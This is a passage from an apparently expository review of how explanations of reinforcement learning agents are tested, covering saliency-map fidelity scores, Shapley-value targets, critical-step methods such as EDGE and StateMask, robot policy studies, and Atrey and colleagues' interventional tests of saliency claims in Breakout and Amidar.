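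| Game | Q-value, black | Q-value, random values | Advantage, black | Advantage, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | Noise Sensitivity 0.38 (0.40) |
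| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

No approach did best in every test, and the choice of output could reverse a ranking. In Pac-Man with black replacement, SARFA did better than Occlusion Sensitivity on the advantage (1.70 to 1.23) but worse on the Q-value (0.83 to 3.08). None of the inspected SARFA maps marked the in-game score as relevant, while the other approaches regularly highlighted it. The in-game score helps to estimate the Q-value because it indicates how well the game is going, but it rarely helps to choose between actions.

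When the advantage was measured with random replacement values, random maps scored higher than every approach in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins were only 0.02, and the results varied so much from state to state that differences this small could easily be due to chance. These two results therefore show only that none of the approaches was clearly better than random maps. In Pac-Man, SARFA scored −0.74 on this test, well below the −0.22 for random maps, although it had the best score when the replacement value was black.

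Huber and colleagues had noticed during tuning that the results depended on how each approach covered parts of the frame when making its map. They therefore ran Occlusion Sensitivity again with grey squares and SARFA with blurred circles. The change reversed the Pac-Man results:

| Approach and output | Insertion with black | Insertion with random values |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
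| Occlusion with grey squares, Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| SARFA with black circles, advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles, advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |

With these settings, both approaches also beat random maps in Frostbite and Space Invaders when scored against the advantage with random replacement values. So the random maps had won earlier because of the settings, not because saliency maps can't capture the advantage. But no setting worked well with both kinds of replacement. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to a particular kind of change. RISE came closest to doing reasonably well on every test, but it did considerably worse than Occlusion Sensitivity or SARFA when their settings suited the test.

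### Why Noise Sensitivity barely changed

Huber and colleagues also ran the weight-randomisation test from Adebayo and colleagues, starting with the output layer. Most of the maps changed substantially. When only the output layer was randomised, the Noise Sensitivity maps changed much less than the Occlusion Sensitivity maps, even though that layer turns the network's internal signals into Q-values.

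The two approaches differ in how they cover the frame and in how they measure the effect, so the researchers changed one at a time. Replacing the blur with black made little difference. Measuring only the chosen action's Q-value, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps depend far more on the output weights.

The formula suggests a reason. Suppose blurring a patch changes the signals entering the output layer by a vector d. If wₐ is the list of output weights for action a, the change in that action's Q-value is wₐ·d, and the policy formula becomes

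S_π = ½ Σₐ (wₐ·d)²

When the output weights are random and centred on zero, this sum is on average proportional to the squared length of d, so a patch that greatly disturbs the earlier layers will still tend to score highly. The change for a single action, wₐ·d, can be positive or negative and averages zero over many random draws, so a map of that change is much less likely to keep its pattern when the weights are randomised.

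This comparison avoids one of Binder and colleagues' objections to ranking methods by randomisation, because the two versions of Noise Sensitivity use the same blurred frames and network. It shows that summing over all actions hides much of the effect of the output layer. LIME's maps also stayed similar on a measure that compares edges, but Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME always uses the same regions for a given frame.

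### When a feature changes the prediction but not the return

Explaining a value function's output is different from explaining the agent's performance, even though a value function predicts the return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows this with a small grid. States 1 and 2 are in the bottom row, where y = 1, and states 3 and 4 are directly above them, with the goal north of both. States 1 and 3 have x = 1. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. The best action is always to go north, which gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above.

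To calculate Shapley values for state 1, they average the Q-value of going north over the states that match the known coordinates. The four states are equally likely:

| Coordinates known | Possible states | Average Q-value of north | Actual return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Learning y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is known, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5. This value is correct for the prediction, because y reveals that the agent is in the row farther from the goal. But the agent would go north and collect 8 without knowing y, so y contributes nothing to its performance.

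Beechey and colleagues propose explaining the expected return directly. They remove features only when the agent is in the state they want to explain, and let it follow its original policy everywhere else. With only the features C available, the probability of action a in state s becomes

π_C(a | s) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

where p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in state s′ among the states that match the known features. The Shapley calculation then uses the expected return of this altered policy instead of the original prediction. In the grid, every matching state has the same best action, so the agent always goes north and both coordinates get 0.

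A feature can also reduce performance. In another of their grids, the best action is east in state 1 and north in every other state. When the agent is in state 2, knowing x alone is enough for it to choose north, but knowing y alone makes it more likely to go east, so y gets a negative value. They also define a global version, which removes features in every state and averages the results over the states the agent visits. In this grid, the global values are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

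Explaining a policy's actions is different from explaining its performance. Suppose a vehicle turns right at a junction because of a road sign, but turning left would have led to an equally short route. The sign determines the action but doesn't affect the return.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes this example part of a framework with three separate targets: the probability of an action (behaviour), the expected return (outcome) and an estimate of that return (prediction). The vehicle passes two signs, the first pointing right with a distance of 10 miles and the second pointing left with a distance of 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives +10. Both turns are equally good at the first junction, but a right turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map.

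| Junction and target | No features known | Both known | Shapley value of direction | Shapley value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First, expected return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First, predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second, probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second, expected return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
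| Second, predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, a vehicle that knows neither feature turns left half the time for a return of 9 and right half the time for a return of −1, so its expected return is 4. Without the features, the value function averages the returns of 8 and 9 that the vehicle gets when it can read both signs, so it doesn't account for the wrong turns.

A feature can even have opposite effects on the outcome and the prediction. Suppose an agent playing Mastermind with two-letter codes made from A and B guesses AA when the hidden code is AB. The clue that one letter is in the right place helps the agent choose its next guess, so it contributes positively to the expected return. But the clue contributes negatively to the predicted return, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only BB.

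### Credit for an input the policy doesn't use

All these Shapley values require an assumption about how the agent would act without some of its inputs. Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional marginalisation, which averages the policy over the states that match the known features, as in the formula for π_C. The alternative, joint marginalisation, fills in the missing features with values from states the agent visits, even if they don't make sense in combination with the known ones.

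The difference is clearest for a vehicle that follows the sign's direction and ignores the distance. At the first junction, conditional marginalisation combines the distance of 10 miles only with a right-pointing sign, because that distance occurs with no other. Knowing the distance alone therefore makes a right turn certain, and direction and distance get 0.25 each. Joint marginalisation combines the 10 miles with a right-pointing sign half the time and a left-pointing sign the other half. Knowing the distance alone then leaves the probability of turning right at 0.5, so direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0.

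If the explanation is meant to identify the inputs the policy uses, joint marginalisation gives the better answer here, because changing the distance on the sign wouldn't change the turn. Conditional marginalisation measures how much each feature reveals about the action, including through its correlation with other features.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for two reasons. Joint marginalisation can create states that never occur, such as a sign pointing left with 10 miles to go, and a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They also argue that neural networks usually make some use of every input, so a truly ignored feature is rare. But a network may use a feature only slightly, and conditional marginalisation could still give that feature half the credit if it is strongly correlated with one that matters. Conditional averages are also hard to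 calculate for large problems. The largest example in the framework is Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid, which has about 175,000 states.

### Recovering the action or the whole distribution

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) train a network called VisionMask to produce a saliency map for each action, while keeping the agent fixed. Their stated aim is for the agent to give nearly the same distribution over actions when the frame is masked with the map as it does for the original frame. This would make the whole distribution the output that the explanation has to match.

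Their accuracy score checks something narrower, which is how often the agent chooses the same action from the masked frame. Suppose the original probabilities of three actions are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25:

| Probabilities from the masked frame | Same action? | Total variation distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | yes | 0.58 |
| 0.38, 0.39, 0.23 | no | 0.04 |

The first mask passes, even though it turns a close choice into a nearly certain one. The second almost reproduces the distribution but fails. Training also favours the first mask, because the objective is to make the chosen action as likely as possible. A score for how well a mask recovers the distribution would use the distance in the last column.

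VisionMask had the highest accuracy of six methods in all six test environments, ranging from 87.8% in the shooting game VizDoom to 99.6% in the Atari game Seaquest. Some advantage is expected because it was the only method trained to produce this result for the chosen action while contrasting it with the other actions. It also had the best insertion score in all six environments and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros. These scores are less directly tied to the training objective, but they also measure the probability of the chosen action.

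A map can score high accuracy without singling out any part of the frame. RISE reached 90.3% in the racing game Enduro with maps whose values were almost the same for every pixel, and a map that kept the entire frame would reach 100%. VisionMask's training penalises large masks, but the accuracy score doesn't. The choice of replacement value also affects the results. In Super Mario Bros., using the game's background colour instead of black gave VisionMask a better insertion score (67.5% compared with 51.7%) but a worse deletion score (20.4% compared with 16.8%).

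### What a 5% error tests

Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, trained an agent to decide on each lap whether to stop for new tyres and which of three types to fit. They explained its decisions with TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models that process sequences. They checked the explanations over 100 time steps in ten simulated races and found an average error of 124.39. A win earns the maximum reward of 2,500, so they report this as a 5% error and conclude that the importance values are "accurate and consistent with the actual rewards".

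They don't specify which two quantities they compared. They may have run the sum check, which compares the total of the attributions with the agent's predicted return, or they may have compared the total with the rewards the agent went on to collect. In the second case, the error would also depend on how well the agent predicts its return, so a perfect explanation of a bad prediction would score badly. In either case, swapping the lap number's attribution with that of the gap to the car ahead would leave the total and the error unchanged.

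The 5% figure also makes the error look small by comparing it with the reward for winning. The agent's average finishing position was 5.33, and fifth place earns 1,000 while sixth earns 800. An error of 124 is about 12% of the reward for fifth place and more than half the difference between fifth and sixth. The difference in Q-value between stopping now and waiting a lap could easily be smaller than 124, so even an accurate total might not explain the choice.

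Thomas and colleagues also trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and tested how often it chose the same action. The two matched 92.6% of the time in 100 simulated races. But the agent made no tyre stop on 4,780 of the 5,122 laps, so a rule that never stopped would have scored 93.3%. Of the agent's 342 stops, the tree missed 290 and chose the same tyres for only 45.

They then used the tree to find the smallest changes to a race situation that would lead to a different action. On average, these changes involved only 1.63 features, which they present as evidence of fidelity. But the changes are calculated from the tree, so they explain the agent only if the agent's action changes as well. For lap 10 of the simulated Bahrain Grand Prix, the tree's output would have changed to a stop for soft tyres if the car had completed about 4.5 more laps. Running the agent on that altered situation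 would test whether its action also changes to a stop.

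## What goes wrong when inputs are removed from an agent that keeps acting?

Hiding an input from a classifier affects only one output. An agent's action also affects what it sees next, so a tester can either freeze a single state and check how the next action changes, or let the altered agent keep acting and measure its return.

Testing whether removing an input changes the next action can give a different result from testing whether it changes the return. Suppose hiding the lane markings makes a self-driving car steer one degree further left at every step. The next action barely changes, but after fifty steps the car is off the road. Removing an input can also change the next action without changing the return, as when hiding a road sign changes which of two equally short routes the car takes.

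Frozen-state tests take little compute, and researchers still use them for robots. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) tests saliency maps for agents that follow written directions through simulated environments. The test masks the regions that a map highlights and measures how much the negative log-likelihood of the chosen action rises. If masking lowers that action's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the rise is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

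*STAR* (2026) presents a way to adjust vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It uses the gradient of the predicted action to check which pixels matter, and reports that the adjustment concentrated more of the gradient on the object the robot was supposed to handle. But a gradient can't show whether the robot would still finish the task if the object were removed from the image.

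### The fall in return

Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual fidelity score as the difference in an agent's performance before and after the tester perturbs a fixed number of pixels or states. With return as the measure of performance, this is

F = J(π) − J(π₋E)

where J is the average return over many episodes and π₋E is the same policy without the inputs E that the explanation ranks highest. If an agent normally scores 300 points, and hiding the top 100 pixels of each frame reduces this to 120 for one kind of map and 210 for another, the first gets 180 and the second 90. A companion test removes the lowest-ranked inputs, which should hardly affect the return.

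In *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at HAW Hamburg, Helmboldt (2022) adapted the deletion test in this way, measuring how quickly an agent's performance in Breakout fell. The agent was a double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. Helmboldt compared eight kinds of saliency map: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, RISE, and LIME with two ways of dividing the frame. Huber and colleagues had also tested maps on Breakout, but they scored the network's outputs in fixed states.

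*VLA-Trace* (2026) checks whether robot policies need the regions that their attention highlights. It covers the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background with black or a coarse mosaic, lets the robot attempt the task, and records how often it succeeds. It tests four families of vision-language-action models: π0.5, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA. The main results average over the kinds of mask, so they could conceal differences between black and mosaic masks.

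### Randomising the critical moments

Return-based scores can also test claims about which moments mattered. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. The model's last layer gives each time step a weight, which serves as the step's importance. According to the supplement, the model correctly predicted the winner in at least 99% of unseen episodes in each of the three main games.

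Good predictions don't show that the highly weighted steps decided the result. Once a Pong player has missed the ball, the frames reveal the loss, but no action can prevent it. Guo and colleagues therefore tested the weights by changing the game:

1. Take the K highest-ranked steps of an episode and find the longest unbroken run among them, of length l.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of the run.
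3. Take random actions until the end of the run.
4. Let the agent's policy finish the game, and record the change d in the final reward.

The score compares the length of the run with the size of the change:

score = log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

Here T is the length of the episode, d_max is the largest possible change in reward, and a lower score is better. If random actions during 10 of 200 steps turn a win into a loss, the score is log(0.05) − log(1) = −3.0. If turning the win into a loss takes 40 steps, the score is −1.6.

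The score depends on the effect per randomised step, not the total effect. In a game with graded rewards, randomising 2 steps and changing the reward by a tenth of the maximum gives a score of −2.3, the same as randomising 20 steps and changing it by the maximum. When the reward doesn't change, the score is infinite, so an average over episodes needs a special rule for those cases. The formula also ignores the sign of d, so random actions that happen to turn a loss into a win count in the explanation's favour.

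EDGE had the best fidelity scores in Pong and in two games between simulated humanoids, You-Shall-Not-Pass (one tries to run past the other) and Kick-And-Defend (a penalty shootout). Guo and colleagues then found the 30 steps that EDGE most often ranked as critical in 2,000 winning episodes, and forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. The agent's win rate fell by 65.5 points in Pong, compared with 19.9 to 30.3 points for steps chosen by four other methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it fell by 35.1 points, but randomizing the steps chosen by the next best method lowered it by 33.9 points, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

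To find an agent's critical steps, *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one, while keeping the agent's total reward about the same. The critical steps are those where this network leaves the agent's action in place. Across ten games, the total reward changed by 5.17% on average and by at most 14.98%. A small change in reward isn't enough to show that the network found the critical steps, because a network that never randomised an action would produce no change at all. The training objective can include a bonus for randomising more steps, but the paper sets the bonus's weight to zero in five of the ten games.

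They also ran the fidelity test from EDGE on 500 episodes of each game, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. StateMask scored best in every game, whether K was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the steps. Some advantage is likely because StateMask learns from random actions and the test also uses random actions. In a separate experiment, they forced the agent to act randomly at the top 10% of steps. The table shows the change in its win rate, in points:

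| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Highest state-value | Largest gap between best and average Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 |
| DouDizhu, a card game | −29.9 | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 |

In Pong, randomising the steps with the highest state-values did almost no harm, because the choice of action doesn't always matter in a good situation.

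These experiments use random actions, so they can show that the agent needed to act well as the ball approached, but not whether it was responding to the ball or the opponent's paddle. To test that, the tester has to hide one of them and let the policy choose its own actions.

### Small changes that compound

Suppose hiding an input leaves each action unchanged with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 actions in an episode stay the same is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of episodes, the agent takes at least one different action, which can lead it to states it would not otherwise have reached. Its later actions may then differ because it is in a different state.

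For example, hiding the score display might make an agent in a maze turn left instead of right at one junction. In the left corridor it meets a monster and loses 500 points. Hiding the display caused the loss, so the loss should count in a measure of the agent's performance. But it doesn't show that the agent uses the display to avoid monsters.

A one-step test, run alongside the full episodes, helps separate the display's direct effect on each action from effects that build up as the agent keeps acting. The tester records the states from an unaltered episode, hides the display in each state separately, and counts how often the action changes. If it changed in only 1% of states, that would show that the display rarely affects the choice directly, even if hiding it for full episodes greatly reduced the return. The tester can also hide the input for a single step and then let the original policy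 finish the episode, as Beechey and colleagues do when they explain the return from one state.

Neither check covers states that the agent reaches only after the input has been missing for longer. A driving agent that stays in the middle of the road may not rely on the crash barrier until someone hides the lane markings and the car drifts to the edge.

### Reliance or fragility

An agent may do badly after any disturbance, whichever input the tester removes. Suppose a Breakout agent normally scores 400 points. It scores 50 with a black patch over the ball, and 90 with a patch of the same size moving over other parts of the screen. Covering the ball lowers the score by 350 points, but covering other parts lowers it by 310, so only 40 points of the drop are specific to hiding the ball.

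The random patches have to match the real one in size, shape, movement and duration. For EDGE and StateMask, the equivalent control is a randomly chosen run of steps of the same length, because ten random actions at any point might make a humanoid robot fall over. Cheng and colleagues argue that randomising truly critical steps should change the reward more than randomising any other run of that length. However, their main comparisons are with other explanation methods, so they don't show how much randomising a randomly chosen run would change the reward.

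Matched patches don't solve every problem, because a missing object can itself be misleading. In Breakout, a screen with no ball means that the player has to launch a new one. An agent that can't see the ball might keep pressing the launch button instead of moving the paddle, which would be sensible if the ball were really gone. A patch that moves over the background doesn't create this false impression.

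Removing an input can also improve performance. Guo and colleagues studied a runner in the game You-Shall-Not-Pass whose opponent had learned to trick it by falling. When they hid the opponent from the runner at the steps EDGE marked as critical, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points. The opponent's movements had affected the runner's actions, but a score based on how much the return drops would be negative for them, lower than for an input the runner ignored.

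### Inputs that survive in memory

An agent may still have information about an object after the tester removes the object from the current frame. Helmboldt's Breakout agent received the latest four frames so it could estimate the ball's path. If the ball was at positions 10, 14 and 18 in the three earlier frames, the agent can work out that it is now near 22. Hiding the ball in only the latest frame might have no effect, even if the agent depends on the ball completely.

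Removing the ball from all four of the agent's input frames keeps the agent from seeing it in older ones. If the tester hides it only in new frames, the agent still has three intact frames at the first step, two at the second and one at the third.

With a recurrent network, the tester has to remove the input for longer, because the network's memory can keep information from much earlier. Hiding the ball from the start of an episode would change the agent's actions, so the agent might never reach the state that the tester wants to explain. Instead, the tester can replay the recorded actions while showing the network frames without the ball. The game then reaches the same state, but the network's memory has formed without the ball in view. Guo and colleagues also keep feeding observations to a recurrent policy while the agent takes random actions, so that the memory has no gap.

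Removing an input from the whole history still leaves indirect traces, such as bricks that disappear when the removed ball hits them. It also can't show which earlier frames the agent used. A memory formed from a long sequence of altered frames may be even further from what occurred in training than a single altered frame is.

### Moments too rare to show in an average

Suppose a car's warning light is on for one step in every 1,000, and hiding it always changes the car's action at that step. Hiding the light then changes 0.1% of all actions. If hiding the speedometer changes 5% of actions but never affects the return, averaging over all steps makes the speedometer look 50 times as important as the light.

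If missing the light causes a crash, the return may show that the light matters, but only if the light comes on during the test. If it comes on in 2% of episodes, a tester who runs 20 episodes has a 67% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need about 150 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Averaging can also hide the moments that decide a particular game. In its main fidelity test, EDGE used the same weights for every episode with the same result. Step 60 therefore had the same rank in every win, whether or not the ball was near the paddle then.

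A tester can save states where the warning light is on, start extra episodes from them and report those results separately. This works only for situations the tester already knows about or can find by searching. The tester also has to decide how much weight to give each situation, because a rare crash and a frequent small delay may reduce the average return by the same amount.

### Luck and differently trained agents

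Random events in a game can easily hide the effect of an input. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of σ = 100 points per episode, and hiding an input lowers the average by 10. If the tester runs n = 100 episodes with the input and 100 without it, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n )

where ρ is the correlation between the returns of paired episodes. With unrelated episodes, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 14.1, larger than the effect. If each pair starts from the same random seed, so that the same random events occur, ρ might be 0.9. The standard error is then 4.5, and a fall of 10 stands out.

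Matched seeds become less effective once the altered agent acts differently. If the game draws a random number for every monster on the screen, an extra monster in one episode shifts all the later draws, so the two episodes' random numbers no longer match.

Even a precise result applies only to the agent tested. Two agents trained with different seeds can score equally well while relying on different inputs, so a claim about a training method requires testing several agents. Guo et al. and Cheng et al. repeated their experiments three times but explained only one trained agent per game, so the variation they report doesn't show how much the results would change with another agent.

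Comparing the two papers is also difficult. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, random actions at the steps chosen by EDGE lowered the runner's win rate by 35.1 points in Guo and colleagues' experiment and by 2.6 points in Cheng and colleagues'. Both papers used runners from the same public collection, but they randomised different numbers of steps and trained EDGE separately. The results don't show which difference mattered.

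### Robots that lose an input partway through a task

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) combined several of these controls when testing OpenVLA-OFT on 30 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. For each task, they recorded a successful run and divided it into phases at the points where the robot's movements changed. During chosen phases, they then replaced one or more inputs, such as the camera images, the robot's readings of its own position or the instruction. The main replacements were an average image, average position readings and an empty instruction.

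Every altered run started from the same initial state and continued to the end, with new observations from each state the robot reached. The researchers calculated a Shapley value for each kind of input in each phase, using task success as the output. They drew 128 random orders of the inputs and phases for each task and used the same seed within each order.

The timing of a replacement matters especially with this model because it plans several actions from one observation. If the tester hides the camera image only during the third to sixth of eight planned actions, the model never receives the altered image. Kim and Park therefore placed the phase boundaries at the points where the model receives new observations.

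The input with the largest contribution changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, so an average over the whole task would have hidden when each input mattered. Some of these changes could be noise, since two inputs with similar Shapley values could easily swap ranks by chance. In a single run, adding an input can change success only by −1, 0 or 1, so with 128 orders the standard error of a Shapley value can be as high as 0.09.

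Kim and Park also found that their method identified the information critical to success more faithfully than a one-step measure of how much the robot's action changed. This supports letting the robot keep acting, but the result is partly expected because their method and the faithfulness test both depend on final success.

Inputs from different phases can substitute for each other. Suppose a robot succeeds in every run with all its inputs, in 80% without the early camera images, in 90% without the late ones, and in 20% without either. The late images add 10 points when the early ones are available, but 60 points when they aren't. In pairs of inputs that overlapped in this way, Kim and Park found that the later input's contribution rose about 3.3-fold when they replaced the earlier one. Because they chose the pairs in a way that guarantees a rise, only its size is informative.

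Two kinds of recovery are possible after an early loss of input. The robot's arm can move back towards its original path, and later inputs can make up for the loss and help the robot finish the task. The robot can finish without returning to that path, for instance if it reaches around the other side of a bowl but still picks it up. The distance between the original and altered paths is therefore a poor measure of whether the robot succeeds.

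The phase boundaries stay at the times set by the successful run, so if losing an early input slows the robot, a replacement meant for the grasping phase may begin while the robot is still reaching for the object. The score would then combine the input's role in reaching with its role in grasping.

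## Do explanations of game-playing agents hold when the game is changed?

A saliency map marks pixels, but people who use one to study an agent usually want to understand its strategy. Inferring the strategy from those pixels takes further reasoning, which can go wrong even if the map is accurate.

Greydanus and colleagues reasoned this way about an agent that played Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching games without saliency maps, the researchers thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. They changed their minds after seeing the maps, which marked little except the agent's paddle as the ball approached and didn't mark the ball itself. After the kill shot, the maps marked only the ball.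 The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent were fully predictable. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfit to that opponent.

The researchers may be right, but the maps also fit other explanations. They blurred only the latest frame, so the agent's recurrent network could still have held the ball's path in memory. They say the second map no longer marked the paddles because neither paddle could affect the outcome. That doesn't fully explain the map, because if no action mattered, it isn't obvious why the policy should still respond to the ball. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested the inference more directly.

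### How often researchers test such claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about agents based on saliency maps, and found 46 in 11 of the papers. The papers treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on in all 46 claims, and also proposed an explanation of its behaviour in 40. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence, and the Pong claim wasn't one of them.

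Two of the three claims came from Annasamy and Sycara, who tested them by changing the game. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a route it had taken in training. The agent followed the old route and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of ships, and the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Rupprecht and colleagues let it play several games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

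Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it's unclear what observation could show this to be false. They recommend that a claim state which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. The claim about the Breakout agent from the first section then becomes that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

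The survey covers papers up to 2019. Saulières lists 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps and notes that most of the experiments used Atari games, which an experimenter can change fairly easily.

### Changing the pixels or changing the game

An Atari game draws each frame from the game state, a record of where everything is. Saliency map methods usually alter only the finished frame. Atrey and colleagues instead altered the game state using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers set each object's position.

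They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stays the same | stay the same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | stay the same | Mirroring the bricks |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | change | Moving the player somewhere else |

The name "fat-hand" comes from research on causal models and describes a clumsy change that also affects something else important. For instance, a tester might move the player away from a nearby enemy to test whether the agent reacts to it. The move also changes which passages the player can reach, so if the agent then acts differently, the enemy might not be the reason.

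How we classify an intervention depends on the claim. Mirroring the bricks keeps the tunnel but moves it from the left to the right, so it's a fair test of whether the agent responds to tunnels in general, but not of whether it responds to tunnels on the left.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents they had trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They made gradient maps, blur maps like those of Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps, which measure the effect of hiding a whole object.

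In Breakout, they shifted the bricks sideways by different amounts as well as mirroring them. If the agent responded to tunnels wherever they were, the saliency around the tunnel should have stayed about the same. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. The saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

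Amidar resembles Pac-Man, with a player who has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player. Since the game is deterministic, one possible reason was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

- They reset the score to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
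- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They fixed it at one value from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of the game. All four changes affected the agent's total reward by varying amounts, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the repeated resets. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance.

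The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its full results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are probably too small, because consecutive time steps in a game aren't independent. When an agent died early, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could also have created some correlation. None of this affects the main finding that the maps were a poor guide to how much harm each change would do.

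The maps were still correct to mark the score, because changing it changed how the agent played. They measured how much the network's output depended on the display, and that dependence can stay the same when the display is misleading. A driver with a faulty speedometer may check it as often as before and still drive at the wrong speed. The experiment can't confirm that the agent used the score to find its way, because a score that counts down from 3,000 is unlike anything in training and might disrupt the agent for other reasons.

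The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them, since enemies close to the player seemed to be brighter. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured the saliency again. For the blur maps, the correlations were as follows, with a negative number meaning that closer enemies were brighter:

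| Enemy | Ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance and saliency were not substantially correlated. But in ordinary play, each of the five enemies was somewhat brighter when it was closer, so the visual impression had some basis in these maps. The relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something else in the game had produced it. Enemy 1 may be an exception, since its correlation after the moves was weak but statistically significant (p = 0.01). For the object maps, the correlations after the moves were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

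### An accurate map with a wrong interpretation

Suppose a Breakout network's preference for moving left depends on whether the second column of bricks is open, but not on whether the ninth is. An accurate map will then highlight a tunnel in the second column, but not one that the tester has moved to the ninth. Both maps are correct, and only the claim that the agent aims at tunnels is wrong. The narrower claim that it aims at a tunnel in the second column could still be true, and might be enough to explain how the agent plays if it always digs there.

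The Breakout and enemy experiments are also limited because they measured how the saliency map changed, not what the agent did. Atrey and colleagues assume that if an agent has learned a concept, saliency on the matching objects should stay similar when the game changes. If saliency changes, the agent may lack the concept, or the map may be an unreliable measure of it. To test behaviour, a tester could move the tunnel, let the agent keep playing and count how often the ball goes in. They could also move an enemy closer and check whether the agent turns away, which is the kind of evidence that counterfactual agreement uses.

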